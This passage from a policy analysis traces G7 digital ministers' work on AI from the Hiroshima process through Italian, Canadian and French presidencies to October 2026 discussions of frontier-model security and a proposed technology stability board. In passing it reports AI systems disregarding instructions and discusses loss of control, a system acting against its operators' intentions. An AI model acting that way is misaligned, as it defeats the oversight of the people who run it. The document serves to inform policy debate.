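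There are signs that law is having a similar effect in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Meta and xAI were among five developers that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and EU compliance deadlines approached. Meta and xAI are the two large American developers that have never answered the OECD's questionnaire, so the deadlines seem to have prompted them to act when the G7's invitation did not. Like the OECD reports, however, the frameworks are written by the companies themselves, and the index found that the five developers' documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

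### A small club and its friends

Another criticism is that seven rich countries and the EU have no standing to set rules for everyone. Rival texts have a broader appeal. China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, twelve days before the G7 released its code. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups. The members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 (飯田, 2025, *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*). The compact covers digital policy in general, including internet access, and provides for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments on AI.

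The UN text has a much better claim than the G7 code to represent the world, and China's is at least addressed to every country. But neither has led to a questionnaire that named developers answer in public.

Japan has responded to the criticism by recruiting supporters. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that share the aims of the process. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU, including the G7 members, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. In February 2025 Japan also set up a Partners' Community of companies and international organisations to support the group's work. It had 52 members by October 2026.

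At a meeting in Tokyo in March 2026 the group produced an action plan for the following year. Its actions are voluntary, but it names who will carry them out, which the ministers' plan at Takasaki did not. The outline in 総務省's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, from Japan's communications ministry, includes:

- workshops on the OECD Principles and the reporting framework, by the OECD, the ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry;
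- seminars and online material on governance and transparency, with Egypt's communications ministry, Singapore's media regulator and companies including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft;
- studies of how the reporting framework fits with national rules, by the Japanese ministry, the Singaporean regulator and Fayston Preparatory School.

The Friends Group shows that the process has support well beyond the G7. But joining requires little of a government, and few companies from outside the G7 have taken part so far. Of the 31 organisations whose reports the OECD published in October 2026, 27 were from G7 countries. The other four were from India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea.

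### Effects on Japanese and European rules

The clearest influence on national rules is in Japan. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, from April 2024, include, with attribution, the Hiroshima guiding principles for organisations involved with advanced AI, and refer developers of such systems to the code. However, like the code, the guidelines are voluntary, and one of the two ministries that issued them had run the Hiroshima Process, so this is mostly Japan applying its own diplomatic work at home.

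The link to Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is looser. The act requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. These clearly could include the Hiroshima texts, but the act does not name them, and it sets no penalties for developers. The communications ministry's report *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (総務省, 2026) covers the Hiroshima Process, the act and the government's AI plan together. This suggests that officials see them as parts of one policy, but it does not establish that the code shaped the law.

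The EU's AI Act imposes much stronger duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A separate Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet them.

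Much of this resembles the Hiroshima code. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU rules. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the centre found that 80% of the questions touched on something the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or slightly under half of all the questions, matched strongly or partly. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse a good deal of it for the OECD, making public some information that it might otherwise give only to regulators.

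The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the G7 negotiators worked partly from EU drafts in 2023, so some overlap was likely from the start and is not evidence that the G7 shaped EU law. Most of the influence that can be documented since then is the EU's influence on the G7 process. In version 2.0, the OECD lists the EU's Code of Practice among the frameworks that companies can cite. Companies also give the law priority. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet the requirements of frontier AI laws, and names California's act and the EU code among them.

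## Italy, Canada and France: the meetings of 2024 to 2026

Italy took over the presidency in January 2024, followed by Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. All three supported the Hiroshima process, but the ministers devoted more and more of their texts to getting small firms and public offices to use AI. They first held a discussion mainly about the risks of the most capable models in October 2026.

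### Italy: guides for small firms, governments and Africa

According to the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*, Italy held three meetings in 2024: at Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March, in Rome on 10 October, and at Cernobbio, near Como, on 15 October. Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprises, and Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, chaired the March meeting. In the March declaration, the ministers thanked the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as "knowledge partners". These organisations wrote much of what Italy presented that autumn.

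Unlike the Takasaki action plan, the March declaration set deadlines. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers backed an Italian proposal for a report, due by the end of the year, on what helps and hinders small firms in adopting AI. They also promised work by the same date on safe and trustworthy AI in the public sector. Both results appeared that October. These promises were modest, since producing a report is much easier than changing how companies or governments behave.

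The public-sector work became the G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector, a voluntary guide for officials that the OECD and UNESCO wrote and the digital ministers welcomed at Cernobbio. It describes how G7 governments already use AI, with case studies that cover both the benefits and the difficulties. It also explains the stages of a project, from first idea to working service, and collects the rules and safeguards that members have introduced for their own agencies.

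The AI Hub for Sustainable Development also began as an Italian proposal in March 2024, when the presidency was collecting ideas for working with developing countries, especially in Africa. Italy's enterprise ministry designed the hub with UNDP and opened it in Rome in June 2025. It aims to help African companies obtain computing power, data and trained staff, partly by connecting them with firms and investors in G7 countries. Two years after the proposal, the ministers credited the hub with "deepening partnerships with Africa" and supporting start-ups, but gave no figures.

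Two groups of G7 regulators have issued statements on AI separately from the ministers. The privacy authorities wrote in 2023 that existing data protection law applies to generative AI, and they addressed AI again in 2024 and 2025, with particular attention to children. The competition authorities warned in October 2024 that a few firms could gain control of the chips, computing power and data that AI developers need.

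### Canada: AI for growth

Canada hosted the G7 leaders at Kananaskis in June 2025. In their statement on AI for Prosperity, they promised a coordinated effort to guide the development and adoption of AI, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*. The statement's two main initiatives were a roadmap for adoption by small and medium-sized firms and the GovAI Grand Challenge, meant to speed up the use of AI in government through "rapid solution labs", in which people from different countries work briefly on a shared obstacle.

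The industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December, with South Korea as a guest. In the G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025), they reported that they had held several of the labs and set up a network of the officials who lead on AI in each government. The network was working on a catalogue of open-source AI tools for governments to share and a plan for using them more widely. The ministers did not say which problems the labs had solved or whether any government had used the results.

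For small firms, Canada launched an SME AI Adoption Blueprint, a collection of practical uses of AI in different industries. The G7's *Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) describes the blueprint's contents as actions that businesses, business associations and policymakers "can broadly implement". Canada also published a toolkit on deploying AI responsibly, mainly for the same firms. Both the blueprint and the toolkit are advisory, and the members' own new commitments were small. They planned to support opportunities for students to work with companies on AI and to keep developing the tools for governments.

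The ministers said little about AI's risks. They wanted AI that "mitigates negative externalities", an economics term for harm to people outside a transaction, but did not name any such harm. They recognised the role of the reporting framework and encouraged the OECD to help readers understand the companies' reports.

In March 2024 the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the rule of law, democracy and human rights. In Montréal, and again in the declaration they adopted in Paris the following May, they mentioned human rights but not democracy. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 may explain the omission, since a declaration needs American consent, but none of the governments gave a reason.

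When Evan Solomon took office as Canada's minister for AI, he said Canada would not "over-index" on regulation and pointed to the United States' and China's lack of interest in it, CKOM reported. In Montréal he praised the G7 as a place to find common ground on basic issues, but added that "every country is going to chart its own path".

### France: the Paris declaration

The ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. Brazil, India and Kenya were among the invited countries, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The declaration had four priorities: secure AI, adoption by small firms together with openness, digital technology's use of resources, and the protection of minors online.

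The ministers were much more specific about security than they had been five months earlier. They recognised in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) that AI systems can have design flaws and weak points that attackers exploit, and that malicious people may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised to "initiate discussions" during the French presidency on making different methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare. The discussions would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI.

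They also planned to keep exchanging methods for detecting AI-generated content. France had built an open-source "meta-detector", which runs the same text or image through several detectors and lets the user compare the results. The comparison is useful because any single detector makes mistakes, though several detectors can fail on the same content.

The work on openness was mostly about definitions. Some developers call a model "open" when they publish only its weights, while others also publish the training code and information about the data. The ministers issued a shared vocabulary for these degrees of openness, with help from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a definition of open-source software. The vocabulary could prevent misunderstandings in contracts and laws, but it does not settle whether a very capable model should be open.

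The G7 and the OECD developed an AI Readiness Tool that small firms can use to assess their digital skills and knowledge of AI. The ministers justified it by pointing out that AI use remained "highly uneven across and within our economies".

The passage on energy is the weakest part of the declaration. The ministers accepted that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids, and said they would "strive to identify and support" solutions and encourage the voluntary sharing of good practice. They set no target for electricity or water use, did not ask companies to publish their consumption, and did not mention climate change or emissions. They "note" France's international overview of ways to save resources, which in diplomatic drafting expresses less support than "welcome". The G7 Research Group's copy of the text has two stray closing brackets in phrases about energy supply. Negotiators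 put square brackets around wording not yet agreed, so governments were probably still arguing over these lines shortly before the meeting.

The ministers went further on children, supporting a common set of seven principles for the online safety of minors, including principles on age checks, parental controls and the design of services. They expressed particular concern about sexual images made with AI and about chatbots that simulate manipulative relationships. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) put this part of the declaration in its headline, ahead of AI security.

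### The online meeting of 20 October 2026

The leaders discussed advanced AI at Évian in June. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also considered a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models.

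By September, warnings about the risks to humans and cases of AI systems disregarding instructions had "prompted global alarm", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). France convened the digital ministers again, online, on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of minors. All the members, including the United States, took part, along with the OECD. France issued a chair's statement on AI security.

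春夏冬, working from the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation, reports that the statement covers two kinds of risk from frontier AI models. The first comes from the systems themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people, in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers had already listed the second kind in May, but the reference to loss of control was new. It goes beyond the "design flaws" of the Paris declaration because it includes the possibility of a system acting against its operators' intentions without an attacker.

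The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage to find, assess and reduce these risks. France specified that this included before a model goes on the market. Acting early matters because some mistakes are hard to undo after release, especially if a developer has published the weights and others have copied them. The ministers did not adopt a particular test or decide what result should delay a release. France also reported that members' approaches were converging, which may be true of testing methods but is less clear for the law.

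On incidents, the participants saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and share information about them. The October statement is about governments informing one another, whereas the code of conduct asks companies to share such information. The ministers did not settle how this would work, but they preferred to draw on existing bodies, such as the OECD, international standards organisations and the testing network, with voluntary help from developers and independent experts.

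The boldest idea was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, including in fast-moving emergencies. Four G7 groups handle parts of the subject: one under the digital ministers, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, one of experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, and one under the foreign ministers. If a model found a serious flaw in software that banks use, all four might have a reason to act, and none would clearly be in charge. A high-level group could solve that problem, but France listed it only as an option that members had been able to consider, and they did not decide to create it.

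The text is also only a chair's statement, so it does not commit the other members. France wrote one sentence in the presidency's name alone, which says that the risks and opportunities of frontier models are inherently global. A month earlier, Canada and 19 other countries had called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). France may have chosen a chair's statement because that format did not require American agreement to every line.

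### Canada's proposal for a technology stability board

Canada wanted a more ambitious institution. At a lunch with AI executives at Évian, several participants supported a forum in which democratic countries could work on standards for frontier models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that, according to an OpenAI official, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Carney used to chair that board, which the G20 countries created in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks to the global financial system and coordinate national regulators.

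In September Carney said publicly that a "technology stability" body on this pattern would make sense. Solomon raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the body would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). When reporters asked him the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to its domestic legislation and to $150 million for Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

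The comparison with finance is imperfect because the Financial Stability Board relies on national regulators with legal powers over banks to put its recommendations into practice. It does not approve banks or their products itself. Outside the EU, G7 governments mostly had no regulator in 2026 that could stop a company from releasing a model, so a technology stability board would depend on companies agreeing to submit their models unless governments also changed their laws. Even so, a shared evaluation could help countries that lack the staff or access to test frontier models themselves.

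On 9 November Canada joined France in a separate agreement. The first signatories were six governments, several civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also supported independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities. A stability board might do some of this work, but Canada and France were the only G7 members among the first signatories.

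The board was still a proposal in December. On the 3rd, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Did the agenda move from risk to adoption?

The table compares what the ministers wrote about AI from Takasaki onwards. The 2024 row follows the Japanese ministry's summary and also includes the commitment to monitor the code.

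| Text | Heading for AI | Risks or problems named | Commitments | Bodies with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takasaki, April 2023 | Responsible AI and global AI governance | Disinformation, copyright, threats to democratic values | Take stock of generative AI; promote interoperable tools | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO |
| Verona and Trento, March 2024 | AI in industry; AI in the public sector | Lack of skills, especially in small firms | Monitor the code; finish work on small firms and government by year-end | OECD, for monitoring |
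| Montréal, December 2025 | AI for growth | Unspecified "negative externalities"; lack of skills and trust | Support students; develop shared tools for governments | OECD, to help readers understand company reports |
| Paris, May 2026 | Promoting secure AI; boosting AI adoption | Design flaws, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, deception | Discuss how to compare risk assessments; share detection methods | OECD, for the small-firm tool |
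| Chair's statement, October 2026 | Security of frontier AI models | Cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, loss of control | None; options only | None; existing bodies suggested |

The claim holds well for 2023 to 2025. The change started under Italy's presidency, before the American election of 2024, so the Trump administration cannot be the whole explanation. It was gradual at first, since the ministers launched their work on small firms and promised to monitor the code in the same declaration. By the Montréal meeting, the ministers had stopped mentioning the specific risks.

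The G7 was still interested in digital technology. The subject took up 43% of the words in the leaders' texts from the 2025 summit, compared with 13% in 2023, according to *G7 France*, a collection of essays published for the Évian summit. Much of the rise is explained by the leaders issuing much shorter texts in 2025.

In 2026 the ministers returned to the risks of AI while continuing to promote its adoption. They gave each its own heading in Paris, then discussed frontier models separately in October. The reversal was only partial, because the most serious risks were listed in the text that commits governments least. After the Évian discussions, PYMNTS argued that national security had replaced safety as the main concern in AI governance. That describes the Paris declaration fairly well, since its clearest examples involve hostile people using AI. It fits the October statement less well,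 because that statement includes loss of control, which is a safety problem even when no one intends harm.

Supporters of the adoption agenda wanted to help small firms, which often lack the staff to judge which AI tools would help them, so the benefits could go mainly to large companies. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, welcomed the Paris agreements for "backing our small businesses to adopt AI" as well as for ensuring safe development, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. TECH7, which represents the technology industry in G7 countries, welcomed the progress under Canada's presidency and wanted France to build on it.

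There is less evidence that the G7's work increased adoption. An essay in *G7 France* says members have made substantial progress since the Canadian roadmap, and cites the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, a German testing programme for small firms and a French guarantee fund of €24 million. But the EU announced its plan in February 2025, four months before the leaders met at Kananaskis, so the roadmap cannot have caused it.

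The critics mostly accepted that adoption was worthwhile and objected to what the G7 had left out. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, argued that countries were competing to profit from AI just as it was becoming more dangerous. They pointed to the theft of model weights, AI's help with weapons and loss of control. They also noted that companies can train a model in one country and deploy it in another, and that the model may then cause harm in a third. They thought the G7 was well placed to respond because its members include leading developers and close security partners.

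Shamir and Khullar, analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, proposed joint research on evaluating models, coordinated disclosure by companies, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and cooperation on export controls. They argued that none of this would require a country to give up a competitive advantage, and that more secure systems would help adoption. The ministers took much the same view of security and adoption in Paris a year later, and in October they discussed evaluation and information-sharing on incidents.
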